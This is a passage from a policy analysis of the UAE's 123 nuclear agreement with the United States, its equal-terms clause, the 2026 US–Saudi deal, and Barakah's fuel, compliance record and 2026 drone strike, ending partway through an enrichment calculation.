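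A refusal would leave the UAE with few legal options. Article 13 would let it end cooperation only if the United States materially violated one of six listed articles or an IAEA safeguards agreement, and the equal-terms clause is not on that list. No court could settle the dispute unless both governments agreed to use one. Under general treaty law, the UAE might claim the right to suspend or end the agreement because the United States had broken a promise essential to the bargain. Even if the claim succeeded, Article 17 would keep the ban in force while American-supplied items remained in the country.

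If the UAE started enriching during the talks, or after they failed, it would therefore violate Article 7. The United States could then use its rights under Article 13.

Some recent descriptions of the clause suggest that it gives the UAE more than this. Cauvery Ganapathy's *US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* says that Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act lets the UAE renegotiate if any country's agreement with the US falls short of the gold standard. But the right comes from the UAE's own agreement, and it depends on what Washington gives countries in the Middle East. Nour Eid, a researcher quoted by DW, said the UAE had reserved "the right to renegotiate". FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote that the UAE "retains the right to revisit that deal", and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that the agreement "permits revision". These phrases are accurate if they mean that the UAE may ask for talks,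 but a reader could wrongly take them to mean that it may change the terms without American consent.

### Egypt's demand for equality with Israel

The clause goes back to a promise that President Nixon made in June 1974 to supply nuclear power plants to both Egypt and Israel. In August 1976 American negotiators initialled identical agreements with the two countries, but President Ford decided not to send them to Congress. Congress passed a stricter non-proliferation law in 1978, so the negotiators had to revise the texts.

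Egypt was willing to accept the new conditions if the United States guaranteed that Israel would get nothing better. Israel was not pressing for an agreement, and the new law would have required inspections of all its nuclear sites, including the secretive reactor at Dimona. *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* (1979) recommended going ahead with both countries, though Vance expected only Egypt to sign soon. To reassure Egypt, he suggested stating explicitly that its treatment would be "no less favorable" than Israel's under any later agreement, and Carter approved.

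Ministers signed the resulting US–Egypt agreement, *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States of America*, on 29 June 1981. President Reagan sent it to Congress a week later (Reagan Library, 1981). By then, the promise covered every non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. The UAE's clause repeats the main sentence of that promise almost word for word, under nearly the same heading.

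But the negotiators changed the provisions around that sentence. The UAE's text includes a procedure for obtaining details of a neighbour's terms and discussing an amendment to match them, which Egypt's lacks. Egypt's Agreed Minute does, however, contain a general duty to consult before any action that would affect the terms of cooperation. The UAE's text has no such duty, so Washington could complete a neighbour's agreement before telling the UAE what was in it. The UAE's remedy is therefore clearer than Egypt's, but it might come too late to influence the neighbour's deal.

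Egypt's clause did affect the UAE negotiations. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service in March 2009 that the clause required the UAE's agreement to be at least as strict as Egypt's. The UAE's agreement was much stricter on enrichment, but it was more generous in one respect, because the UAE had advance permission to send used fuel to France or Britain and Egypt did not. Egypt could have asked for the same permission, but there is no public sign that it did.

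### Whether the ban counts as a "term"

The most important uncertainty is whether the "terms and conditions" that Washington has to equalise include the UAE's own renunciation. The text can be read either way.

On the narrow reading, the clause covers only the terms "accorded by the United States", such as the equipment it will sell and the permissions it will grant. The UAE had already renounced enrichment in its 2008 policy paper, and Article 4 of the agreement calls this a "voluntary decision". So the UAE could not complain that Washington had given it worse terms by recording the UAE's own choice.

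On the broad reading, the ban is a condition of American cooperation like any other, because Article 7 is part of the agreement and the United States can end its cooperation if the UAE violates it. A country that may not enrich has less favourable conditions "in effect" than one that may, whoever first proposed the restriction. Egypt's agreement offers some support for this view, because its equal-terms paragraph adds that the inspections required of Egypt shall be "no more restrictive" than those required of others in the region. Its drafters were therefore thinking about the buyer's obligations as well as what the seller would provide. But the UAE's negotiators left that sentence out, and a supporter of the narrow reading could argue that the omission was deliberate.

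If a neighbour's agreement contained no ban, the UAE could ask for the same freedom on the broad reading, but it would have no claim on the narrow one, because the United States would have given the neighbour nothing extra. If the United States supplied a neighbour with enrichment technology, the UAE would have a claim on either reading. On the narrow reading, oddly, the UAE could then ask for equal access to American centrifuges that Article 7 still prohibited it from using.

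The broad reading is more persuasive for that reason, and because a prohibition attached to an agreement is usually one of its conditions. But neither government appears to have published a legal interpretation that settles this.

Egypt's earlier agreement with the United States is a problem for the broad reading because it gave Egypt more freedom than the UAE would later have. Egypt needed American consent to enrich American-supplied uranium, but it accepted no general ban on enrichment. The United States could also transfer enrichment plants or technology to Egypt through an amendment or a separate agreement. Egypt's agreement was still in force when the UAE's took effect in December 2009. If the clause covers the UAE's ban and applies to existing agreements, the UAE's terms fell short of the American promise from the start.

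The clause most likely applies to terms granted after 2009. It refers to terms that "may be accorded, from time to time" and to "improved terms", which suggests later changes. The UAE also knew Egypt's terms when it gave up enrichment, and it would be strange if accepting a stricter deal had immediately given it a right to complain about that deal. Egypt's older agreement therefore gave the UAE no strong claim, though a new or amended agreement could.

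### Turkey and the Iran nuclear deal

Turkey also had an active 123 agreement when the UAE's took effect, and it had not accepted a general ban on enrichment either. If the clause covers only later agreements, Turkey's does not count, because it came first. If a more generous agreement replaced it, the clause would apply only if Turkey is in the Middle East. In a Carnegie Endowment (2026) discussion, Andrew Leber treated Turkey as part of the region, naming it and the UAE as the only countries there with earlier 123 agreements, though this list omits Egypt. Diplomats working on a Middle Eastern zone free of nuclear weapons have usually defined the region as the Arab League states, Iran and Israel, which excludes Turkey. The UAE could argue for including Turkey, but Washington would have reasonable grounds to disagree.

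The 2015 Iran nuclear deal was a harder political test. Iran is clearly a non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East, and the deal eased sanctions on it in exchange for limits on uranium enrichment, while letting it continue to enrich. The UAE could easily see this as a reward for defiance. Iran had built centrifuges despite UN demands to stop and would keep some of them, while the UAE had given up enrichment before it had a reactor.

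Legally, the UAE's case was weak. In the Iran deal, several governments agreed to limits on Iran's existing programme. It was not a 123 agreement, and it did not authorise American companies to sell Iran reactors or fuel. The UAE's best argument would have been the deal's annex on civil nuclear cooperation, which included help redesigning a reactor at Arak, but the annex did not create the kind of supply relationship that the equal-terms clause compares. The United States had tolerated Iranian enrichment without offering Iran better terms for buying American nuclear goods.

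### The ambassador's phone call

The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, reportedly made the political argument anyway. Representative Ed Royce had warned in 2009 that tolerating Iranian enrichment would make the ban hard to defend to Arab governments. By 2015 he chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee and opposed the Iran deal. In testimony that September, he said Otaiba had told him by telephone that the UAE no longer felt bound by its nuclear agreement with the United States.

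Royce gave more detail to the Associated Press, in a report Dawn carried in October. He recalled Otaiba saying, "Your worst enemy has achieved this right to enrich", and adding that America's friends would now want the same right. But Royce said Otaiba had not explicitly announced that the UAE was abandoning its commitments. Royce had understood him to mean that the UAE had the right to abandon them and was considering it.

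In its reply to the news agency, the embassy neither confirmed nor denied the conversation. It wrote that the government had "not formally changed its views" on the agreement or what it had promised. The word "formally" meant that the statement did not rule out the private complaint Royce described. The UAE had publicly welcomed the Iran deal.

Other members of Congress were already asking whether the deal had unsettled America's nuclear partners. On 3 September, Mac Thornberry and Devin Nunes, who chaired the House armed services and intelligence committees, wrote to the secretaries of state and energy and the director of national intelligence. They asked whether any country with a 123 agreement had told the administration it intended to renegotiate because of the deal. A week later, Representative Michael Turner asked Frank Klotz, head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, whether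 the UAE had sought release from the ban. Klotz said he knew of no such request. The State Department declined to comment to the Associated Press.

Klotz's answer does not contradict Royce, since an ambassador can complain to a congressman without making a request to the US government. Royce was a direct witness, but he was recalling a private call that supported his case against the Iran deal, and the report includes no public account of the call from Otaiba. It seems reasonable to accept that Otaiba complained, but not to treat the call as a UAE decision to leave the agreement. Arab News ran the same story under the headline *UAE has 'right to enrich uranium'*, which presented a reported complaint as a legal entitlement.

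There is no public record of the UAE asking for details or consultations under the equal-terms clause after the call, or seeking an amendment. It left Article 7 in place and did not start enriching uranium. Keeping a promise that its ambassador had reportedly called unfair counts in the UAE's favour. But the UAE was still building its first reactors and had no enrichment programme to give up, so keeping the promise in 2015 required little sacrifice.

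## The 2026 US–Saudi agreement and the UAE's options

The new Saudi agreement is the first clear test of the equal-terms clause. It is a 123 agreement with a non-nuclear-weapon state that borders the UAE, and it contains no general ban on enrichment or reprocessing. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) reports that US Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed it on 20 July and the Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, on 22 July. President Trump sent it to Congress on 24 August.

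### A possible route to Saudi enrichment

The agreement does not permit Saudi Arabia to enrich American-supplied uranium, but it describes how the two governments could agree to this later. Uranium that the United States supplies, or that American-supplied equipment produces, "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing" after they complete a joint study of enrichment and conversion (quoted in Arms Control Association, 2026). The study begins when the agreement takes effect and lasts two years, so it should end around December 2028 if the agreement enters into force in December 2026.

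Accounts of the deal give the enrichment limit as either 5 or 20 per cent because the text includes both figures, for different stages. If the governments approve enrichment after the first study, the limit is 5 per cent uranium-235, or reactor grade. They could raise it to 20 per cent only after a second study, on the more highly enriched fuel that some newer reactors need. The higher limit matters because enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

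Even if the study is favourable, the agreement does not require the United States to supply sensitive technology (Menton, 2026, *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*). It also rules out the transfer of "restricted data", a legal category that includes centrifuge designs. Press reports suggest that any enrichment plant the United States did supply would be a "black box", which Americans would build and run while keeping Saudi staff away from the centrifuges. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state, even in this form.

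What Saudi Arabia could do without American help is less clear. The consent rule covers only American-supplied uranium and equipment, and what they produce. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Davenport cites, Saudi Arabia could enrich alone or with another foreign partner after ten years if the study came out against enrichment. The Arms Control Association thinks the details of that waiting period may be in one of two side letters, which the administration shared with Congress but kept classified. If the ten years started in December 2026, they would end three years before the UAE's ban could first lapse.

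### Inspections without the Additional Protocol

Saudi Arabia has an ordinary safeguards agreement with the IAEA but has refused to adopt the Additional Protocol. A 2020 defence law requires a president who omits the protocol from a new 123 agreement to explain why to Congress, and the Trump administration gave its explanation in November 2025. It negotiated a bilateral safeguards agreement with Saudi Arabia in place of the protocol. The IAEA would carry out the inspections, and its board must approve the arrangement before any joint nuclear work begins.

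This arrangement applies to "covered sites", where the two countries work together. Inspectors could take environmental samples there and visit at the same short notice as under the Additional Protocol. Saudi Arabia would have to describe each building where joint work takes place and submit a ten-year plan for its fuel-cycle activities. At a jointly run enrichment plant, inspectors would therefore have much of the access the protocol gives them.

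Inspectors would have far less access outside the covered sites. According to the Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026), the arrangement does not ensure access to undeclared sites, and it gives inspectors no access to uranium mines or to centrifuge research that involves no nuclear material. If a visit to a covered site left a question unanswered, the two governments would only have to consult the IAEA about how to resolve it. The limited access elsewhere is a serious weakness because a secret plant would not be at a covered site.

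The Nuclear Suppliers Group is made up of 48 countries that coordinate their nuclear export rules. Since 2011, its guidelines have made the protocol or a regional equivalent a condition of selling enrichment technology. The United States had pushed for these guidelines, which are not legally binding.

### Where the agreement stands in December 2026

In early December 2026 the agreement was still before Congress and had not entered into force. Ninety calendar days from 24 August ended on 22 November, but the review period excludes longer recesses. A Reuters report of 2 October, carried by The Jerusalem Post as *Vote on Trump's Saudi nuclear deal expected before December 13*, suggests that the review ends around 13 December, so about three weeks of recess apparently did not count. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf,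 predicts that the agreement will come into force later in December.

Opponents have introduced resolutions of disapproval in both chambers of Congress. House Democrats announced theirs on 17 September (Zengerle, *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*, 2026). Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey introduced another on 15 October, and on 1 December they said they expected a vote that week or early the next. Reuters considered the resolution unlikely to pass both chambers, which Republicans control until January (*US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, 2026). If it did pass, opponents would still need two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto.

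Some of the people involved have changed position since Congress reviewed the UAE's agreement. Markey tried to block that agreement in 2009 and now criticizes the Saudi one for not meeting the standard the UAE accepted. WNYC's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* reported that Brad Sherman, who was also critical of the UAE deal, wrote that Congress should approve the Saudi agreement only with "the same gold-standard safeguards". As a senator, Marco Rubio wrote a bill with Markey that would have required Saudi Arabia to renounce enrichment and adopt the Additional Protocol, but as secretary of state he co-signed the memorandum that went to Congress with the Saudi agreement, which requires neither.

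The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) noted that if the 90 days did not end before this Congress did, the agreement would have to go to the next one. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. Even if the agreement takes effect before then, they could try to pass a law attaching conditions to nuclear exports, and Merkley and Markey have promised to keep seeking restrictions.

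On 23 July Trump posted that the deal was "totally subject to Saudi Arabia joining" the Abraham Accords, the 2020 framework through which the UAE and others recognised Israel. He also wrote that there would be "no enrichment". The agreement contains neither condition, and Trump sent it to Congress unchanged. According to AGSI, White House officials still insist that cooperation will go ahead only if Saudi Arabia joins the accords. CSIS's *Will the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Proceed?* calls it odd that Trump's statement seemed to equate the UAE's nuclear programme with Iran's.

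The Saudi agreement may not take effect as soon as its congressional review ends. The UAE's agreement took effect only when the two countries exchanged diplomatic notes, two months after its review ended. If the Saudi agreement needs the same step, Trump could withhold the American note while he presses Saudi Arabia to recognise Israel.

### The two sets of terms

The Saudi agreement is more generous than the UAE's on enrichment and inspections, but it appears to restrict Saudi Arabia's choice of suppliers more.

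| Subject | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Does it engage the clause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment and reprocessing at home | General ban, whatever the material's origin | No general ban; US consent needed for American-supplied material | Yes, if the UAE's ban counts as a "term" |
| Joint work on enrichment | No equivalent study; no transfers of enrichment technology under the agreement | Two-year study, then talks on possible transfers | Probably, once the study is on offer |
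| Enriching American-supplied uranium | Only abroad, with US consent | Possibly at home, to 5 per cent and later 20 | Yes, at the latest when Washington consents |
| Inspections | Additional Protocol required before US exports | Bilateral safeguards at covered sites | Arguably, but the UAE has little to gain |
| Choice of suppliers | No exclusive American role; South Korea built Barakah | List of "qualified suppliers" that both governments agree | No; the UAE's terms are better |
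| Length | 30 years | 30 years | No |
| Recognising Israel | Not a condition | Trump's demand, absent from the text | No |

The supplier list may be less restrictive than it sounds. It can include non-American companies if both governments agree, and the Arms Control Association cites reporting that a side letter lets Saudi Arabia use foreign firms that offer better terms. Washington could still cite the list to argue that Saudi Arabia accepted commercial limits in exchange for more freedom on enrichment, so the UAE's terms were no worse overall. That argument would not help Washington if the clause compares the agreements item by item, a reading that fits the text better.

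The strength of a UAE claim also depends on its timing. After the July signing, the UAE could already say that Washington had "agreed" better terms with a neighbour. That argument is weak while Congress can still block the agreement and Trump says he will not carry it out without a further Saudi concession.

The UAE would have a much stronger claim if the US–Saudi agreement entered into force. Saudi Arabia would then have a working agreement without a general ban on enrichment, which matters if the UAE's ban counts as a term. The joint study would also begin, and the UAE could object to it even if the clause covers only what the United States offers, because the United States would be offering Saudi Arabia a form of cooperation that it does not offer the UAE.

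The UAE would have reasonable grounds to ask for consultations as soon as the Saudi agreement took effect, because the UAE's own agreement rules out the main outcome that the Saudi study would explore. Those grounds would remain even though, as Washington could point out, a study gives nobody permission to enrich uranium and the UAE can already ask for a review of its agreement.

The UAE's claim would be strongest if the United States agreed in writing to Saudi enrichment or transferred an enrichment plant. Under the agreement's schedule, either is very unlikely before the end of 2028. If Saudi Arabia instead enriched its own uranium in centrifuges from another country, the United States would have supplied nothing, and the UAE would have to rely on the argument that its own enrichment ban was a less favourable condition.

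### Does the deal undercut the UAE's restraint?

Saudi Arabia resisted both the Additional Protocol and a ban on enrichment for more than a decade, and it now has an agreement that requires neither. The UAE volunteered the ban and accepted the Protocol. Other countries could reasonably conclude that holding out gets better terms. The Arms Control Association warns that they may seek similar deals, and names the UAE as one that could try to renegotiate. *Nuclear Mirage*, an earlier article from the association, argued that an American-built enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia would undermine the US policy of keeping terms equal across the region.

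Critics also worry about Saudi Arabia's intentions. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, his country would "follow suit as soon as possible". Menton finds the concessions on enrichment gratuitous for a country whose nuclear programme has barely begun. But she concedes that only two of the 26 US 123 agreements in force, those with the UAE and Taiwan, meet the gold standard, so the Saudi agreement does not depart from a rule that most partners follow. This is a weaker reply to the UAE, because the clause compares the UAE's terms only with those of its neighbours.

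Richard Nephew had expected a worse agreement because of press leaks, but in *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* (2026) he argues that the published text handles enrichment reasonably well. The study must consider US national interests and proliferation risk as well as economics. He thinks its coverage of conversion will stop Saudi Arabia from producing large quantities of the gas that centrifuges enrich, some of which could otherwise go to a secret plant. He considers the bar on restricted data a firm legal barrier, and he argues that the need for American consent throughout gives Washington an effective veto over Saudi nuclear projects. He is still concerned about the risk of Saudi cheating and the precedent the agreement sets.

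In Brookings' *Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks*, Robert Einhorn, a former State Department official, also argues for approving the deal alongside measures to reduce those risks.

Nephew's argument is persuasive about plants and material that the United States supplies. It is weaker if Saudi Arabia can wait ten years and turn to another supplier, which outsiders cannot check while the side letters remain classified. If he is right, the UAE has less reason to fear that Saudi Arabia will soon start an enrichment programme, but the UAE's terms are still stricter, since Saudi Arabia would need American consent to enrich and the UAE may not enrich at all.

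Some opponents of the deal exaggerate what the UAE could do about this. *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (Krakoff, 2026), a press release from Merkley's office, warns that the UAE "could opt out" of both the gold standard and the Additional Protocol. The UAE could not change its 123 agreement without Washington's consent, and amending it would not end the protocol, which is a separate agreement between the UAE and the IAEA.

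### What the UAE could do

The UAE does not appear to have made any official public statement about the Saudi terms or using the equal-terms clause. The Arms Control Association's detailed account of the deal discusses a possible renegotiation without citing any Emirati official. This silence is weak evidence of the UAE's intentions, because the UAE has little reason to commit itself before the agreement takes effect.

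Outsiders have been more willing to predict what the UAE will do. Before the signing, an article on Energy Central argued that the UAE was sure to demand equal treatment if Washington let Saudi Arabia make nuclear fuel, and that poor relations between the two neighbours made this more likely. The UAE also has a security motive for seeking enrichment. Iran attacked almost every country in the region in 2026, and the Atlantic Council's *With a Saudi deal, the US begins ‘Plan C’ for nonproliferation* predicts that many of their leaders will conclude they would benefit from a nuclear deterrent. These circumstances would also make other governments more suspicious if the UAE asked to enrich uranium.

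**Staying silent** would do the UAE little harm for now. The clause sets no deadline, so the UAE could wait until the study ends or until Washington permits Saudi enrichment, when its claim would be stronger. The UAE would also keep its reputation for restraint, which its supporters cite when they argue that it can be trusted with advanced chips. But American officials might take a long silence to mean that the UAE accepts the difference. They might also settle the terms of a Saudi plant before the UAE objects, without considering what they would have to offer it.

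**Asking for details** is the first step in the clause and would not commit the UAE to anything further. The UAE could ask privately once the Saudi agreement took effect. The most useful information would be in the side letters, particularly whether and when Saudi Arabia may enrich independently. But the United States could refuse to share classified letters. If the request leaked, critics in Congress would present it as proof that the Saudi deal was already undoing the UAE's pledge. A request during the current review would be especially awkward, because it would help senators trying to defeat an agreement the White House supports.

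**Seeking an amendment** could mean asking for much less than an end to the ban. The UAE might first request a joint study like Saudi Arabia's. If the study took place in the United States, it would probably not breach Article 7, which restricts activities on UAE territory. The UAE would then have the same information as its neighbour before deciding whether it wanted more. A study in Abu Dhabi would be riskier, since Washington could regard it as an activity "relating to" enrichment.

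Removing the ban would restore formal equality and give the UAE the option to enrich later, but the UAE would have little immediate use for that option. Barakah already runs on imported fuel, and its four reactors would be a small market for a commercial enrichment plant. The drawbacks would come sooner. The UAE would give up its claim to the gold standard and have to change its own nuclear law. The amendment would also go before Congress, where many members of the majority party already think the Saudi terms are too loose. Removing the ban would make most sense if Washington had actually approved enrichment in Saudi Arabia, because it could then hardly argue that enrichment in the Gulf was unacceptable in principle.

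The UAE could also ask to drop the Additional Protocol condition, but it would gain almost nothing. It already meets the condition, and the IAEA's stronger conclusion about the UAE's programme depends on the protocol.

**Trading restraint for other benefits** may offer the UAE more than an amendment would. The UAE could promise not to invoke the clause, or to keep the ban even after it might have lapsed, in return for guaranteed fuel supplies or a share in an enrichment business abroad. Brookings' *A way forward on a US-Saudi civil nuclear agreement* earlier suggested that Saudi Arabia might invest in a US-based enrichment operation. A similar investment would suit the UAE, and Article 7 would allow it. It would also help the United States, which does not enrich enough uranium for its own reactors.

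The UAE could also ask for something outside the nuclear field, such as security commitments or easier access to AI chips. There is no public sign that it has linked the clause to chips, and the clause would not oblige Washington to discuss such a trade. If the UAE asked for something in return for keeping a promise it had already made, American officials might reasonably wonder whether it would do the same with later promises.

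## Barakah and the record of keeping the pledge

By early December 2026 the UAE had been bound by its treaty ban on enrichment and reprocessing for almost 17 years. For more than ten of those years it had no working reactor, so it had little reason to enrich uranium and no used fuel to reprocess. How much credit the UAE deserves for keeping the pledge depends on when Barakah started up, where its fuel comes from, and what the UAE would have gained by making that fuel itself.

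### Building the plant

In 2009 ENEC, the state nuclear company, took bids from GE Hitachi, a French group led by Areva, and a South Korean consortium led by KEPCO. The Koreans won in December, the month the 123 agreement entered into force. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the contract covered four APR1400 reactors and their first fuel for about $20.4 billion, much of it at a fixed price. The consortium expected to earn another $20 billion by helping run the reactors for 60 years.

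The UAE still needed American suppliers. Westinghouse belonged to the winning consortium, and Korean engineers had developed the APR1400 reactor from Westinghouse's System 80+ design. In 2012 the US Export-Import Bank approved $2 billion to finance American parts and services for the plant, mostly coolant pumps and controls.

| Unit | First concrete | Expected commercial operation | Actual commercial operation |
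|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | July 2012 | 2017 | April 2021 |
| 2 | April 2013 | 2018 | March 2022 |
| 3 | September 2014 | 2019 | February 2023 |
| 4 | July 2015 | 2020 | September 2024 |

Each unit was about four years late. The builders finished unit 1 in March 2018, but Nawah, the company that ENEC and KEPCO had set up to operate the plant, was not ready. The national regulator, the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR), made more than 400 adverse findings on Nawah's readiness, which delayed the start-up by at least 18 months. Nawah struggled partly because its Emirati and Korean staff had to work together in English, which some of them did not speak well enough. FANR issued the operating licence in February 2020.

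The 2009 nuclear law created FANR, which licenses and oversees every nuclear activity in the country. Its first director general, William Travers, had been a senior official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. FANR and ENEC are both state bodies, and Abu Dhabi's finance department was lending up to $16.2 billion of the project's $24.4 billion, so the government bore much of the cost of the delay. The government still let FANR delay its most prominent energy project. This is good evidence that the UAE takes nuclear safety rules seriously, although FANR would face a much harder test if the country's rulers wanted a centrifuge plant.

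The four reactors have a net capacity of 5,348 megawatts. They generated 40 terawatt-hours in the year to September 2025, a quarter of the UAE's electricity, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Barakah Nuclear Energy Plant completes first year of full fleet operations*. That is about 85 per cent of their maximum possible output. Abu Dhabi relies on the plant more than the country as a whole does. MEES, an energy newsletter, put Barakah's share of the electricity on the network of the emirate's state power buyer at 36 per cent in 2024. ENEC estimates that the plant has saved the country more than $9 billion in liquefied natural gas, Aletihad reported.

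### Where the fuel comes from and where it goes

ENEC buys each stage of fuel production abroad. In August 2012 it signed six contracts to supply the plant's first 15 years, which it forecast would be worth about $3 billion. Areva and Russia's Tenex agreed to supply, convert and enrich uranium. Urenco, a European company, agreed to enrich it, ConverDyn of the United States to convert it, and Uranium One and Rio Tinto to sell natural uranium. In *Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation Awards Nuclear Fuel Supply Contracts* (2012), ENEC presented this strategy as a result of the UAE's decision to forgo enrichment and reprocessing at home.

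Having contracts in several countries makes it harder for any one of them to cut off the plant's fuel, but the shares are uneven. Tenex was to supply about half of the enriched uranium, according to World Nuclear News' *Bilateral secures UAE fuel supply*. ENEC has since added a uranium contract with Kazakhstan's Kazatomprom.

KEPCO's fuel subsidiary makes the enriched uranium into fuel assemblies in South Korea. World Nuclear News' *Korea to supply more nuclear fuel for Barakah* (2026) reported on 1 December that the subsidiary has made enough for 12 reactor cycles and has now confirmed six more. In July 2025 ENEC signed a second manufacturer, the French company Framatome, which will make Barakah's assemblies in Washington state. The first of these assemblies arrived later that year for testing. In 2024 ENEC also invited bids for a factory in the UAE to put fuel assemblies together from their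 components, which Article 7 allows.

The Framatome contract could prolong the ban with each delivery of American-made fuel under the 123 agreement, because the ban continues after 2039 for as long as American-supplied items remain in the UAE. A government planning to escape the ban when the agreement expires would have had a reason to avoid this fuel, so the contract is a modest sign that the UAE has no such plan.

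Operators replace about a third of a reactor's fuel every 18 months. According to ENEC's *Fuelling the Barakah Plant*, the used assemblies spend about five years under water in pools beside the reactor, after which they can go into dry concrete and steel casks. The pools in this reactor design can hold 20 years' worth of used fuel. About 1 per cent of used fuel is plutonium, so the plant produces roughly a tonne of plutonium a year. The UAE has not decided where the fuel will finally go. It could build its own repository, share one with its neighbours, return the fuel to suppliers or send it to France for reprocessing.

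### The compliance record

The evidence for compliance has improved over time, and so has the difficulty of the test.

| Period | What was in the UAE | What supports compliance |
|---|---|---|
| December 2009 to December 2010 | No nuclear material under inspection; ban in force at home and by treaty | Little inspection; no industrial base for enrichment |
| December 2010 to early 2020 | Plant under construction | Additional Protocol in force, with wider access for inspectors |
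| Early 2020 to about 2022 | Fuel in the first reactors, but no used fuel yet | Full accounting for nuclear material |
| 2022 to 2024 | Used fuel building up in the pools | IAEA's broader conclusion for each year |
| 2025 to December 2026 | Four working reactors, and war from February 2026 | No known accusation; American-made fuel delivered in 2025 |

The IAEA's findings are only indirect evidence that the UAE has complied with Article 7, but the United States has not publicly accused it of a breach. The United States also let American-made fuel go to Barakah in 2025, which it would have been very unlikely to do if it suspected a secret centrifuge plant. No other government, and no inspector, appears to have publicly alleged a breach.

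The UAE has therefore kept the pledge for 17 years, as far as anyone outside its government can tell, but the early years are weaker evidence of its commitment. It had no used fuel of its own to reprocess until the first refuelling, around 2022. It could in principle have enriched uranium at any time, but it had no reactor to supply until 2020.

The UAE moved much more slowly on export controls for its traders, the main worry in Congress in 2009, than on rules for its own reactors. It adopted the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export guidelines in 2022, 13 years after the 123 agreement, according to Ganapathy's table of the UAE's non-proliferation commitments. The delay broke no promise in the agreement.

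### Barakah in the 2026 war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iranian drones and missiles struck the UAE for weeks. On 17 May three drones entered the UAE from the direction of its western border. Air defences intercepted two, but the third hit an electrical generator outside Barakah's inner perimeter and started a fire. Unit 3 lost its outside power supply.

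A reactor needs electricity even when it is off, because its fuel keeps producing heat that pumps have to carry away. Emergency diesel generators supplied unit 3 for about 24 hours until outside power returned. Operators shut a reactor down because of the power loss, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in Arab News' *IAEA says it is offering technical support to UAE after attack* (2026). Nobody was hurt, and radiation levels stayed normal. According to the Arms Control Association's *Drone Strike on UAE Nuclear Plant Raises Concerns* (2026), this was the first known case of an operating commercial reactor losing outside power because of a military attack.

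It is less certain who launched the drones. Emirati defence officials said they came from Iraq, which suggests that one of the Iran-backed militias there launched them. The United Nations' press summary of an emergency Security Council meeting, *Disaster Narrowly Averted in United Arab Emirates*, calls them Iranian. The Arms Control Association noted that nobody had independently verified who was responsible.

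The UAE told the IAEA about the strike at once and later asked it to examine the response. World Nuclear News' *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (2026) reported in October that a six-person team had spent eight days in the country and concluded that the plant's staff and FANR had acted effectively. The team also recommended making critical infrastructure more resilient and coordinating safety and security better. The UAE deserves credit for its openness, but the team was examining safety and emergency planning, so its findings are not evidence about enrichment.

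There is no public sign that the war has interrupted Barakah's fuel supply. Ships must pass through the Strait of Hormuz, where Iran has attacked shipping, to reach the plant. But one reactor's reload weighs only perhaps 50 to 70 tonnes and lasts 18 months, so trucks could bring it overland from a port outside the strait.

The war gives the UAE reasons both for and against wanting its own enrichment plant. A country under attack might want fuel that no foreign supplier can withhold, or the option of building a nuclear weapon. But an enrichment plant would be a target. The United States and Israel bombed Iran's plants at Natanz and Fordow in June 2025, and a hostile neighbour could do the same to one in Abu Dhabi. Domestic enriched uranium would not have helped Barakah's unit 3 in May, when the plant lost electricity but still had plenty of fuel.

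### More reactors, and investments abroad

A larger reactor fleet would strengthen the commercial case for enrichment, but the UAE has not committed to building one. In 2023 KEPCO and ENEC reportedly discussed two more reactors at Barakah, and MEED's *Barakah One* listed a project for units 5 to 8 as on hold. The UAE still had no approved programme by October 2026, according to the World Nuclear Association's *United Arab Emirates* (2026). ENEC and the state oil company ADNOC are evaluating small reactors and ways to use Barakah's spare heat in oil and gas production.

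The UAE could also invest in enrichment abroad without breaking Article 7, and ENEC's founding role included making nuclear investments in other countries. In May 2023 ENEC signed a memorandum on fuel supply and investment with the state-owned China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation. Such a memorandum is only a statement of interest, and ENEC does not appear to have bought a share in a foreign enrichment plant.

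### What enrichment at home would be worth

The industry measures enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which express how much effort it takes to divide uranium into a richer part, the product, and a poorer part, the tails. The calculation gives each stream a value that depends on its share of uranium-235, written as x:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln[x / (1 − x)]

The work needed is the value of the product plus the value of the tails, minus the value of the natural uranium that went in. To make one kilogram of fuel at 4.5 per cent, with tails at 0.25 per cent, a plant needs 9.22 kilograms of natural uranium at 0.711 per cent and leaves 8.22 kilograms of tails. The formula gives values per kilogram of 2.780 for the fuel, 5.959 for the tails and 4.869 for natural uranium:

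2.780 + (8.22 × 5.959) − (9.22 × 4.869) ≈ 6.9 SWU

There are two ways to estimate Barakah's yearly fuel needs. The first uses the weight of a full core, which the IAEA's *Status Report* (2020) on the APR1400 gives. A full core contains about 91 tonnes of uranium, so if each of the four reactors replaces a third of its core every 18 months, together they use about 81 tonnes a year. The second uses the plant's electricity output. Generating 40 terawatt-hours takes about 119 terawatt-hours of heat, which requires about 107 tonnes of uranium at the IAEA report's average of 46.5 megawatt-days per kilogram. The results differ because "a third" is a round figure and because the time fuel stays in the reactor can vary.

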